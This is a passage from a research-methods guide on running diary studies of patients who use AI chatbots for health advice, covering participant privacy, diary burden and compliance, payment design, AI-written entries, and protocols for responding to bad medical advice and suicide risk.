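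The simplest way to protect other people whom participants mention is not to collect details that identify them. The diary form can ask, "Was this about you or someone else? If someone else, please give only your relationship, such as 'my mother'." It can also remind participants to cover other people's names in screenshots. When a study is about caregiving, the researchers should ask the ethics board whether they need the relative's consent or can get a waiver. Removing names does not always protect relatives, because a participant's inherited disease also reveals something about their brothers and sisters.

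### How a table of participants can identify someone

Interview papers often include a table with one row per participant. Cao and colleagues list each patient's sex, exact age, health condition, number of clinic visits and chatbots, and the code that labels their quotations. Seven of the 25 rows are unique by sex and age alone, and all 25 are unique once the condition is added. A stranger could not name anyone from this, but a sister or colleague who knows that a particular woman took part could use the code in her row to find everything the paper quotes from her, including what she thinks of her doctors.

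Broader categories can still leave a participant identifiable. Splitting these patients into under 25 and 25 or over gives groups of 15 and 10, but the older group contains only one man. To hide him, the table would have to leave out sex or age, and the text could report separately that the study had 21 women and four men. Researchers can test any table by counting how many participants share each combination of details, then merge categories until no group is smaller than, say, three.

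Suppose the woman with the numb toes turns out to have diabetes. Her details might change like this:

| Detail | In the team's file | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 45 or over |
| Condition | Type 2 diabetes with nerve damage | Long-term condition |
| Clinic visits in four weeks | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Home | A named small town | The country |
| Family detail in a quotation | A cousin with diabetes | A relative with a similar illness |

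Readers lose information when a report gives a participant's diagnosis only as a "long-term condition". The term could mean anything from eczema to cirrhosis, and bad advice is far more dangerous for someone with cirrhosis. Listing the diagnoses separately, without ages or participant codes, restores much of that information.

Tables of totals are safer but can still make individuals identifiable. Volpato and colleagues published only totals for their 24 participants, but several categories of country, ethnicity and gender contain just one person. They could have merged most of these into "other" or "prefer not to say".

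### Letting participants check what others will read

In other respects, the same study is a good model. The researcher corrected the automatic interview transcripts against the recordings and ran anonymisation software on all the files, then searched by hand for direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, meaning details that could identify someone when combined. Participants then received their own anonymised data and had 10 days to report anything they wanted removed.

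The last step matters because software can find a surname, but only the participant knows that her sister would recognise the story about the dog. It also came before Volpato and colleagues shared the diary entries, chats and interviews much more widely by depositing them with the UK Data Service, where people can register for a free account to use its collections.

Ten days may be too short for patients to review their material, since they could spend all of them in hospital. Researchers can agree on a convenient date with each person, offer to go through the material by phone, and keep the data of anyone who does not reply out of the archive. Some patients will not want to reread a month of entries about bad days, and a list of the passages the team plans to quote may be enough for them.

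Participants can also help decide how far to disguise their identities. *Understanding Recovery Colleges Through Partaker Narratives* (van Wezel, Muusse and colleagues, 2026) studied people at a Dutch recovery college, where people with mental health problems learn from one another. The study was not about AI. Its three main participants read drafts of their own stories, said which details could identify them and chose how far to disguise themselves. The researchers changed names and some family relations, gave ages in ten-year bands, and sent the revised versions back for confirmation. One woman asked for her story to be updated about two years after the diary because she had since found paid work.

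### Keeping the diary light enough

People who had been ill helped to design the diary in the recovery college study. The academic researchers had planned to signal participants several times a day, but colleagues who attended the college objected. One said that being asked "How do you feel now?" five times a day would be very stressful, and another said that health care already overwhelmed them with questionnaires. The team settled on an entry every other day for a month, with the option of a second month. Each entry covered up to five themes, such as social support and self-confidence, with a yes-or-no question and space for reflection. Participants could choose their themes, and all of them kept all five.

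van Wezel and colleagues report completion for three women, who filled in 15 of 31 entries (48%), 13 of 16 (81%) and 21 of 31 (68%). The woman with the highest rate stopped after one month and the other two continued for a second, but three people are too few to show that length made the difference. The women's own explanations are more useful. One often forgot the diary when she felt unwell, because anxiety left no room for anything else. Another, tired after long working days, wrote less as time went on. She also missed a week during trouble at work, and her next entry described thoughts of being better off not here. In a study of AI use, a gap like that could hide the very days on which a patient relied on a chatbot most.

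Participants could still find questions uncomfortable after choosing the themes themselves. One found it confronting to be asked whether she was in charge of her life, because illness had taken away so much of that control. Participants should be able to drop a question partway through the study, once they know how it feels to answer it on a bad day.

The women could also see charts of their own answers on personal web pages, but these received only one visit during the diary period. In the closing interviews, the women and the researchers looked at the charts together, and the women themselves explained the patterns. If time is short, researchers can skip the web page and bring a printed chart to the interview.

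Researchers should plan for flare-ups from the start. The form can include a one-tap "too unwell today" button that counts as a complete answer and doesn't reduce the patient's payment. Once she feels better, the researcher can ask one question about the gap, such as "Did you look for any health advice on those days?" Cao and colleagues contacted participants who had missed more than three days in a row. That is sensible, but an exhausted patient may feel nagged, so researchers should ask each person beforehand whether she would want a message and whether it should go to her or a relative.

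Voice input helps people with painful hands, poor eyesight or little energy, and Cao and colleagues offered it for every open question. But it can garble the names of medicines, and a patient who shares a bedroom or a hospital ward may not want to answer aloud. It should be optional, with a quick check of any medicine or dose before the entry is submitted.

### Whether to leave out the sickest people

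One argument for excluding ill people is that taking part could harm them. A diary takes energy that very ill people may not have, and repeated questions can make them dwell on frightening symptoms. Some cannot give valid consent, and people who depend on a clinic may find it hard to refuse its study. Ill people also receive many requests to take part in research. PREPARED, a European research ethics project, objects to one researcher after another seeking information from people in difficult situations.

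The argument against excluding very ill people is that they use chatbots anyway and often have the most to lose from a bad answer. If researchers study only healthier users, they can miss the harm a chatbot does to ill ones and conclude that it is safe. Volpato and colleagues excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health and acknowledge that their findings may therefore miss how such people come to trust AI. Medication use is also a poor measure of risk, because this rule excludes someone who has been stable on an antidepressant for ten years but admits someone in crisis who has never seen a doctor.

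Studies can miss the sickest people even when no rule excludes them. One woman at the recovery college wrote to the researchers at the start to warn that they would recruit only people the college had helped, since the others tend to leave. Cao and colleagues wanted to include a wide range of illnesses, and some participants had cancer, but recruiting through social media produced a group with an average age of 25. The group included almost no older patients, who have more illness and use chatbots less.

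Under the World Medical Association's 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them. The balance depends on the research question. Researchers lose little by leaving dying patients out of a study of how people make sense of routine blood tests, but they need them in a study of how people with advanced cancer use chatbots. In either case, researchers can exclude people for a specific reason, such as being in an acute crisis or being unable to consent even with support, but not because of a diagnosis or a prescription.

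If someone is too tired to keep the full diary, a researcher might phone once a week for ten minutes and write the entry for them, or a relative might type while the patient talks. Both options reduce privacy. For example, a patient may not mention having asked an AI about dying if her husband is typing. Patients should choose who helps them and have at least one conversation alone with the researcher.

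## Running the diary period and judging the quality of entries

Once an ethics board approves the study, the researcher's main job during the diary period is to notice when entries stop, arrive late or change character, and to find out why. If the woman with the numb toes joined the four-week study, her diary might run like this:

| When | What she does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | Goes through every question in an introductory session and fills in a practice entry about an old chat | Tests the reminders and screenshots on her phone |
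| The next two days | Makes one practice entry alone, and one "nothing today" | Clears up anything she misunderstood |
| Days 1 to 28 | Makes an entry after each search for health information and answers one question every evening | Checks daily that entries arrive, and contacts her after three silent days |
| Days 29 to 38 | Answers only the follow-up questions on earlier entries | Prepares the exit interview |

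Cao and colleagues also held their introductory session three days ahead and explained each item. *How do people feel about sleep diaries?* found that patients at one sleep clinic filled in their diaries better when staff handed them over in person with an explanation. This is only a correlation, and patients who collected a diary in person may have been keener anyway. But *Diary keeping in asthma* (1993) also attributed poor completion partly to incomplete instructions and unreasonable expectations of patients.

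Reminders help, but they can't make up for a diary that is awkward to use. *A review of randomized controlled trials* describes a trial in which patients with paper diaries received five times as many reminder calls as patients with handheld computers, but kept to the schedule less often (48% against 86%). In a phone diary, the evening question can also serve as the reminder.

Daily checks can also influence what people write. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, a researcher read the entries, praised good ones and suggested improvements. This feedback probably produced fuller entries, but a patient praised for describing how she double-checked an answer may start double-checking more often. In a study of ordinary use, it is safer to comment only on practical faults, such as an unreadable screenshot.

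A message to a participant who has missed some entries could read: "We haven't heard from you since Sunday, which is fine. If you'd like to carry on, just answer tonight's question. Please don't fill in the days you missed." Without the last sentence, many people will fill in those days from memory.

### Entries filled in later

The best-known evidence comes from Stone and colleagues (2003), in *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries*. They asked people with chronic pain to record their pain three times a day, at set times, for 21 days. Some used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry. Others used a paper diary in a binder that logged when it was opened, so the researchers could compare those times with the ones patients wrote down.

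Patients with paper diaries handed in cards indicating that they had completed 90% of their 63 scheduled entries within 15 minutes of the set time, but logs of when the binder was opened supported only 11%. On 32% of days the binder was never opened, yet patients submitted more than 90% of the cards for those days. Actual compliance with the electronic diary was 94%.

A 15-minute margin is strict, but according to PharmaVoice, a trade magazine, a 90-minute window raised the real figure only to 20%. The 94% needs more caution because the electronic diary had extra features to encourage compliance, and the research team included staff of Invivodata, a company that supplied such diaries. An ordinary web form may get much lower compliance.

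A time stamp shows when a patient sent an entry, but not how long after the event she wrote it. *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations* describes 34 people with Parkinson's disease who recorded their symptoms electronically for every half hour over six days. One group of 18 was about an hour late on average, while another group of 15 was more than four hours late and missed nearly three times as many entries, so an average delay for the whole study would not have described either group.

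In a study of chatbot use, a donated log or a screenshot may let researchers measure the delay between a chat and its diary entry. Without either, signs that a participant filled in missed entries later include several entries sent within minutes of each other, or an entry about Tuesday that mentions something the participant learned on Thursday.

A patient who writes on Friday about a question she asked on Tuesday can still copy the question exactly from the screen, but she will remember less accurately how worried she felt before asking it. Researchers can therefore mark each entry as same-day, next-day or later, and use the late ones for what the patient asked and did, but not for how she felt or whose idea something was.

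Compliance with the evening question is easy to calculate. If a patient answers it on 24 of 28 days, and 20 of those answers arrive before noon the next day, her completion rate is 86% and her on-time rate is 71%. Compliance with event-based entries can't be calculated without her chat log, because researchers don't know how many chats she should have recorded.

### Entries that get shorter

Here are two invented entries by the woman with the numb toes:

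- **Day 2:** "Toes still numb after my bath. Asked if new shoes could do it because I bought some last week. It said tight shoes can press on a nerve. Felt a bit silly for worrying."
- **Day 19:** "Asked about toes again. Same answer. Fine."

Answers that get shorter over time can be a sign of fatigue. Participants may also choose the same point on both worry scales every time, stop sending screenshots, or repeat whole phrases from entry to entry. The simplest check is to compare the typical length of each person's answers each week with that of their own first week, since some people are brief from the start.

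But the second entry could also be an accurate account of a dull exchange. If the screenshot shows a long conversation with new advice in it, she probably skipped the details. The study itself can also cause repeated wording. Anyone who followed the fill-in-the-blanks paragraph that Mittal and colleagues offered would have written much the same sentences on all eight days.

Patients also tire of keeping a diary when they have nothing to report. *Experiences With a Multicomponent Digital Behavioral Pain Management Intervention for Adults* reports that some people with sickle cell disease found a daily pain diary tedious or redundant on pain-free days and worked out their own ways of dealing with it. Researchers then can't be sure what a quick answer means. When a patient's entries get shorter, it is better to offer her a less demanding form for the remaining weeks than to ask her to try harder.

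### What a silent day means

A day without an entry may mean that the patient didn't use AI, had no time, or felt too ill to pick up the phone. These explanations have almost opposite implications for a study of health advice.

Ordinary events such as holidays explain some missed diary entries. In *Feasibility of Collecting Diary Data From Asthma Patients Through Mobile Phones*, patients sent no reply on 38% of days. Replies dipped around Christmas and New Year's Eve but did not fall steadily over time. Feedback would have been most useful from the four patients who replied least, but they also missed the focus group about the diary.

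Other gaps are related to the illness. *Electronic versus paper diaries* compared a paper diary with an automated phone diary, both kept by the same patients during radiation treatment for head and neck cancer. Patients recorded 40 doses of extra pain medicine on the 98 days when they filled in only the paper diary, but only two on the 115 days when they completed only the phone diary. They may have skipped the call on bad days or found medicines easier to write down on paper. A researcher with only the phone diary would have missed nearly all of those doses.

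For these reasons, the diary must let patients report "no use today", and researchers must never infer it from silence. Suppose a patient reports using a chatbot on 10 of 28 days, reports no use on 8, and doesn't respond on the other 10. Counting the missing days as no use puts her usage at 36% of days. Leaving them out gives 56%, and counting them all as use gives 71%. The evening question could offer four answers: "Yes, and I'll add it now", "Yes, and I've already recorded it", "I didn't look for anything today" and "Too unwell today".

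Cao and colleagues asked patients to note "No consultation today" on days without one. The 25 participants reported consultations on 587 of a possible 700 days. The paper's account of the diary period does not separate the other 113 days into those without a consultation and those without an entry.

### When the diary changes the behaviour

Reactivity is a particular risk because health professionals also use diaries as a way of changing people. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* lists engaging people in monitoring and reflecting on their own behaviour among the reasons for using them. A diary about chatbots can work in three directions:

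- **More use.** The form reminds the patient that the chatbot is there, and she may feel she ought to have something to record.
- **Less use.** Every chat now costs five minutes of writing, so she may save up her questions or not ask. There is a hint of this in Reddel, Toelle and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of adherence to peak flow monitoring*, a study of people with asthma who measured their breathing at home. Those who also had to keep a written diary used the device less (a median of 64% against 91%), though the groups were small.
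- **Better use.** When she copies out "what causes numb toes", she may notice how little it tells the chatbot, and mention her age and medicines next time.

Comparing early entries with late ones is the usual check, but it can mislead, because fatigue and changes in the illness also alter entries. A chat log that covers the month before the study is much better. These figures are invented:

| Period | Health chats in her log | Diary entries |
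|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | 3 a week on average | None |
| Week 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Week 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Week 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Week 4 | 3 | 1 |

According to the log, she went back to her usual three chats a week and recorded fewer of them, so the diary alone makes it seem that she almost gave up on the chatbot. The jump in week 1 could be reactivity, but she may also have joined because a symptom had just got worse. If half the participants start their diaries two weeks after the others, the researcher can see whether such jumps follow the start of the diary or happen anyway, although 25 people are too few to measure a small effect.

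The log can also show that a participant got better at using AI during the study. If her questions averaged six words before the study and 25 in week 4, keeping the diary may have taught her to ask better questions, and researchers should not present her week 4 questions as typical.

### What the payment rewards

Cao and colleagues paid $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation, plus $10 to everyone who completed the study and the interview. For the 25 people in the analysis, this comes to $880.50 for 587 entries and $250 in completion payments, or $1,130.50 in total.

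Besides favouring frequent use, the scheme paid nothing for "No consultation today", the same as for not answering. Patients therefore had no financial reason to open the form on days without a consultation, which makes missing days harder to interpret. A neutral scheme would pay $1.25 for every day the patient answers, whatever the answer, and keep the $10. If all 25 patients answered every day, it would cost $1,125.

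| Patient | Paid per consultation | Paid per day answered |
|---|---|---|
| Consults on all 28 days and reports each one | $52 | $45 |
| Consults on 8 days and reports 20 quiet days | $22 | $45 |
| Consults on 8 days and is silent on the other 20 | $22 | $20 |

Under the neutral scheme, one tap on "nothing today" earns as much as five minutes of writing, so a tired patient may tap it even after a long chat. Researchers can reduce the temptation by asking two short questions on quiet days, such as "How was your health today?" and "What, if anything, did you do about it?", which also provide useful data. Paying every week also helps, because a patient who stops in week three keeps what she has earned without having to ask.

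Paying per entry does less harm when little money depends on it. Volpato and colleagues gave vouchers of £30 to £39, so at most £9 depended on the number of entries. It also does less harm when participants look back at old chats, as in Chen and Hiniker's study, which paid up to $30 depending on the number of entries. Those participants could have padded their diaries, but the payment could not have changed how much they had already used the AI.

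### Entries written by AI

Participants in a diary study of the health questions people ask chatbots may also use a chatbot to write their entries. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial use, such as help with translation or wording, from full delegation, in which an AI completes the study with little or no human involvement. A patient who asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes still supplies the facts, but if she only asks it for "a diary entry about a health question", the researcher learns nothing about her from the entry.

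No study has measured how often participants use AI to write their entries in diaries of AI use, but there are estimates for online surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the typing of 928 people on Prolific and found that about 9% gave answers consistent with AI or other outside help, despite measures to deter it.

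Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a much lower figure, under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. That study looked only for surveys that a chatbot had completed by itself, and people who paste in a chatbot's answers are apparently a larger group. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test. The two Prolific estimates date from mid-2025, before AI agents that can fill in a web page were widely available, so today's rates may be higher. Patients who have met the researcher and are writing about their own illness may be less tempted to use AI than people who do surveys for a living.

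Mittal and colleagues told participants not to use AI for their entries, disabled copying and pasting in the form, and had an author check the entries every day. They removed people whose entries stayed poor after repeated feedback, but paid everyone who finished, whether or not their answers passed the checks.

Disabling paste has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and some seemed to have bypassed the block. In a health diary, it would also stop patients from pasting in the question they asked the chatbot, which the form requests. Asking people not to use AI is less restrictive. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected no one of using AI in the group they had asked not to, compared with four of 50 in the group they hadn't asked, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

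Several signs can point to AI, but each has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|
| Pasted text in a box meant for the patient's own thoughts | She drafts in a notes app, or translates her words first |
| Far fewer keystrokes than characters | Dictation or predictive text |
| Every optional box filled, with answers of similar length | She is conscientious, or thinks she must fill them all |
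| The same order and phrasing each time, with vague personal details | The study's own template, fatigue or a limited vocabulary |
| A high score from AI-detection software | Short entries or writing in a second language |

Some researchers exclude participants over a single warning sign. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) excluded anyone who pasted even one answer. In a health diary, the same rule could exclude a woman with arthritis who dictates into another app and pastes the result.

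*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports the pattern of even, complete answers. The researchers had AI agents imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. In one survey, the agents typically answered 10 open questions, while people answered two. In another, the agents' shortest answers were about six words long, compared with two for people. A score based on such patterns detected AI responses better than software that judges each text separately, but when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 5% of people, it caught only 27.7% of the AI responses.

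At those rates, if two of 25 diarists had AI write everything, the score would flag an average of 0.6 of them and 1.2 of the 23 honest diarists, so about two in three flags would be wrong. Unlike one-off surveys, diaries let researchers compare an entry with the patient's earlier ones. A sudden change in her style is more informative than any general threshold, though she may, for example, have switched to dictation because her hands hurt.

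AI-detection software is a poor basis for accusing participants of using AI to write their entries. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic texts that non-native English writers had produced before ChatGPT existed. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, found that an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, and they could not confirm who was autistic. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often, which is a problem for diary studies because entries are often short.

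*If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) removed some submissions "as a precaution", without definitive proof of AI use. In a study of 25 patients, each such removal shrinks the sample by 4%, and the person removed may well be disabled or writing in a second language. Such patients may also depend most on a chatbot to understand their doctors.

It is fairer to allow help with wording and ask about it. The form can include an optional question, "Did anything help you write this?", with the answers "dictation", "translation", "AI", "another person" and "no". This gives honest patients an easy way to report help, though some people will not admit to using AI. All the Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study denied it, including those whose pasting had raised suspicion. If the form also records how patients enter text, it should log only patterns such as typing or pasting and never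 sensitive content, as WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises.

When an entry shows two different warning signs, the researcher can call the patient and ask about something only she would know, such as where she was when she asked the chatbot her question. If she can answer, the entry stays. Researchers can use an entry that AI has reworded as evidence of what the patient asked and did, but should not quote it as evidence of how she felt, because the chatbot may have chosen a word like "reassured". If she wrote a rough version first, in any language, the researcher should ask for it.

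## Responding to bad medical advice and signs of distress

A researcher who reads diary entries as they arrive will eventually see a patient about to act on bad advice. Cao and colleagues warned patients that chatbots do not replace professional care, then followed a "strict no-intervention protocol" they had decided on in advance.

In 478 of the 587 entries (81%), the patient had consulted an LLM but no clinician, so the researchers were often the only people who could have noticed a mistake. Cao and colleagues warn of "misplaced calm", in which a gentle, thorough answer reassures a patient about a symptom that needs urgent care. A diary can record the resulting delay in seeking care while there is still time to shorten it.

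### The case for staying silent

The team's stated reason was to observe ordinary use. A fuller defence is that the patients would have used chatbots anyway, that correcting them would prevent the study from observing ordinary use, and that researchers are not the patients' clinicians.

All the patients had used LLMs before they enrolled, but the researchers also introduced them to tools and paid more to those who reported more consultations. One woman with kidney stones had used LLMs only a few times before the study, but by her 25th entry she was comparing her chats to talking with an old friend. Three of the 25 patients used eight different tools each, which doesn't look like ordinary use. Without chat logs from before the study, nobody can say how much of this the study caused. Even if the study caused none of it, and the researchers were therefore not responsible for the bad advice,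 they would still have a copy of that advice.

Routinely correcting bad advice would spoil the study, because patients would soon learn what the researcher thinks of chatbots and some would stop reporting advice that she might criticise. Similarly, *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* argues that contacting people after every injury they report would defeat the purpose of a study of self-injury without intent to die, and might discourage reporting. But it accepts that researchers may contact someone who reports strong suicidal intent, because this leaves the study's goal intact. Rare corrections affect little of the data. If a team calls two of 25 patients halfway through a four-week diary, the calls affect 28 of 700 diary days, or 4%.

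The third premise limits what researchers can say. They have not examined the patient, and an LLM's answer may be reasonable even if it contradicts her doctor. One of Cao's patients took an LLM's advice to have only one round of a treatment her doctor had recommended, and the doctor later agreed that this was workable. A researcher who had corrected her would have been wrong. Researchers can still tell a patient, "Please ask your pharmacist about that tablet today," because that takes no medical judgment.

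### How far a duty to act extends

The argument for acting is that the researchers asked for this information, may be the only people who have it, and can prevent serious harm with a phone call. The duty is stronger if they also chose or supplied the chatbot. Dartmouth researchers built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, and gave participants unlimited access for four weeks. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. The trial still produced usable results, but it tested whether a treatment worked, and such corrections would disturb a study of ordinary use more.

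A duty to act can't reasonably cover every error. If researchers corrected some minor errors, patients might take silence about the others as approval. The duty also can't cover anything that patients leave out of the diary or that nobody has read yet.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not reading entries during the study and telling participants so. *SIMON*, the protocol for a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, gives two reasons: experts don't agree on how to determine a person's current level of risk, and the app uploads data only over Wi-Fi. This approach is honest, and it makes sense for a study that collects hundreds of ratings by phone. It suits a diary of medical advice less well, because staff already check every day that entries arrive and would have to avoid reading them.

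### Where other studies set the threshold

*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 26 students each used the mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa for two weeks. The researchers measured well-being at the start, after two weeks and after four, using five questions scored from 0 to 100. Anyone who scored 50 or below, which can indicate depression, received information about support such as the university's counselling service. The study admitted only current students, partly because others could not have used that service.

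Twelve of the 26 students were below the threshold on the first day. A cutoff that picks out nearly half of the participants works for sending information but not for deciding whom to call. Two weeks is also a long gap if someone's mood collapses on day three, although these students did talk to a researcher every week. Volpato and colleagues excluded people taking mental health medication, but that screens people only at the start and doesn't help a participant who becomes distressed later.

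Studies of people at risk of suicide respond much faster. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes a study that asked young people to rate their current urge to kill themselves from 0 to 10. A score of 6 to 8 brought up a message encouraging them to seek help. At 9 or 10, the app told them that staff would call within 12 hours and alerted the clinical team. If the team couldn't reach the participant within two hours of trying, they called an emergency contact. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, investigators contacted participants within 15 minutes of an alert and called their parents if there was no answer after another 15 minutes.

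Clinicians can respond quickly to an alert and still not reach the person. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a system in which clinicians responded to alerts from an AI wellness chatbot. In the second phase, 172 of 650 participants (26.5%) triggered at least one alert within 30 days, either in a questionnaire or in conversation. Clinicians first tried to reach them after 11.5 minutes on average, but spoke or exchanged messages with only 73 of the 172 (42%). One participant didn't respond to calls, emails or texts after the first alert. A month later, they triggered another alert, answered a text and described concrete plans for suicide. The clinician arranged a welfare check, at which the participant denied any intent.

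These participants came from online research platforms, so they had probably never met the team. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* describes an app trial in which clinicians reached people within hours after 11 of 12 alerts. A diary team that has already spoken to every patient should come closer to that rate.

### What experts agree on

Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, looked for agreement on how to run phone-based studies of people at risk of suicide. Their panel included scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts. The panelists answered an anonymous survey, met for a day to discuss the results, and then answered a revised survey. The researchers counted 70% agreement as consensus.

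| Question | What the panel agreed on |
|---|---|
| Should researchers exclude or remove people because their risk is high? | No |
| How often should someone read the answers, if software can't send alerts? | At least every weekday |
| How soon should staff respond to imminent risk? | Within 12 hours of learning of it |
| Is an automated message enough at high risk? | No, a person should make contact |
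| How does one tell low, moderate, high and imminent risk apart? | No consensus |
| Should staff ask the emergency services for a welfare check at high risk? | No consensus (50% in favour) |

The panel was reluctant about welfare checks partly because police contact can be dangerous for people from ethnic minorities. It did agree on what to ask when judging risk: whether the person wants to die, intends to, has a plan, and has the means to carry it out.

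These rules are expert opinion, not trial results, and the panel had in mind people recruited because they are at risk. For a diary of physical illness, the rules are a reasonable minimum but allow long delays. If a patient writes something alarming at 10 a.m. on Friday, just after the daily check, the team could read it at 9 a.m. on Monday and respond at 9 p.m. The patient would have waited 83 hours even though the team met both time limits.

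### Whether asking about suicidal thoughts does harm

Many researchers are afraid to ask participants about suicide. In a survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research could increase participants' risk. The evidence is mostly reassuring. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that people had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts after exposure to questions or material about suicide (an effect size of −0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation). Some of this drop may be because many people take part when they feel worst and then improve with time. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a review of 13 articles, found no significant harm.

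Some participants can react badly even when the group average shows no harm. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, prompted 82 people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt four times a day for 21 days. Their mood ratings did not worsen over the study, and 69% later called the experience positive. But 22% said taking part had worsened their mood, and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects.

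The safety plan urged participants to contact the team immediately if the study affected their mood, but nobody did. Researchers therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that a diary is harmless.

*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had answered similar questions for about six months after leaving psychiatric care. Some said that a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though none described a prompt leading to suicidal behaviour. Several doubted that people would be able or willing to answer during a crisis. A patient who suddenly stops writing may therefore be in more danger than one who writes about feeling low. Kivelä and colleagues called anyone who had not responded for 72 hours, mainly to fix technical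 problems, and such calls can also serve as welfare checks.

Leaving the question out is also risky. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that software reading people's written answers was particularly likely to miss suicidal thoughts unless a question asked about them directly. A diary about numb toes and blood tests would give patients even less reason to mention such thoughts.

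### A protocol for 25 patients

The protocol below assumes a four-week diary study of patients who chose their own chatbots. A trained research assistant reads all new entries once a day, including weekends. A nurse or doctor on the team, who should not be the patient's own, reviews anything the research assistant flags.

| Level | Typical entry | Response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The chatbot recommended a useless foot cream | None until the exit interview, when the researcher goes through the error | After the diary ends |
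| Concerning | The patient stopped a prescribed tablet, or is ignoring a symptom that is getting worse | The clinician decides whether to call and suggest that she contact her doctor or pharmacist | The same day the assistant reads it |
| Urgent | Chest pain, an overdose, or a plan for suicide | The clinician calls, then tries the person the patient has named, then the emergency services | Immediately after the assistant reads it |

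The assistant should judge the danger to the patient, not the quality of the chatbot's answer. Sound advice that a patient misunderstood is more urgent than terrible advice that she dismissed. When the assistant can't decide between two levels of urgency, the higher one applies.

Suppose the woman with the numb toes writes on day 6, "Blister on the numb foot. Didn't feel it happen. It says keep it clean and wait." A wound she can't feel needs prompt attention, especially if she might have diabetes. The assistant therefore flags the entry, and the nurse calls her and says, "I read what you wrote about the blister. I can't tell you what it is, but please ring your surgery today." The nurse doesn't mention the chatbot, so the woman has less reason to censor her next entry.

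To detect distress, the form asks the five well-being questions and a direct question about suicidal thoughts once a week. Anyone who scores 50 or below sees a list of support services, and anyone who reports suicidal thoughts also gets a call from the clinician. In the first phase of their study, Glasner and colleagues asked about suicidal thoughts only during working hours so that a clinician could respond right away. A diary team can do the same by scheduling these questions for, say, Tuesday morning. Emergency numbers should appear on every screen because the team will usually be unavailable when a patient needs help.

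Patients need to know all this before they start. Participants in the study by Glasner and colleagues were surprised when a clinician called, even those who remembered reading that it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, and another wanted to know how long the wait would be. The page could read:

"We read entries once a day, at about 9 a.m. If we think you may be in danger, a nurse will call you. If we can't reach you, we may call the person you have named, and if necessary the emergency services. We will not correct everything a chatbot gets wrong, so our silence does not mean the advice is right. Please don't rely on us in an emergency."

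The nurse can also make a short test call during the introductory session, so that the patient recognises the number.

After any call, the team should record the date, the level, what the nurse said and which entry prompted it, and mark all of the patient's later entries as "after contact". The patient stays in the study, and the researchers check whether their main findings change when they leave out the marked entries. A call also affects measures of how long patients delay seeing a doctor. If the nurse calls on day 6 and the patient sees her doctor on day 7, the researchers know only that she would have waited at least six days without the call. Statisticians call such a value censored, and recording it as seven days would make the chatbot look safer than it was.

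### What the protocol costs

If 25 people each write an entry every day for 28 days, the assistant has 700 entries to read. At five minutes each, that takes 58 hours, or about two hours a day. The number of calls is harder to predict. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trials in which weekly surveys could trigger a call from a clinician. In the first four weeks, a trial with 279 sailors produced 37 alerts, and one with 69 veterans who had depression or suicidal thoughts produced 115. For 25 people, those rates would give about three alerts or about 42. The estimate below uses 11, based on the rate in the second phase of Glasner and colleagues' study. Its hourly wages, share of flagged entries, and time per review and per call are assumptions.

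| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads 700 entries, 5 minutes each, at $30 an hour | 58 hours | $1,750 |
| Clinician reviews 35 flagged entries (1 in 20), 15 minutes each, at $100 an hour | 9 hours | $875 |
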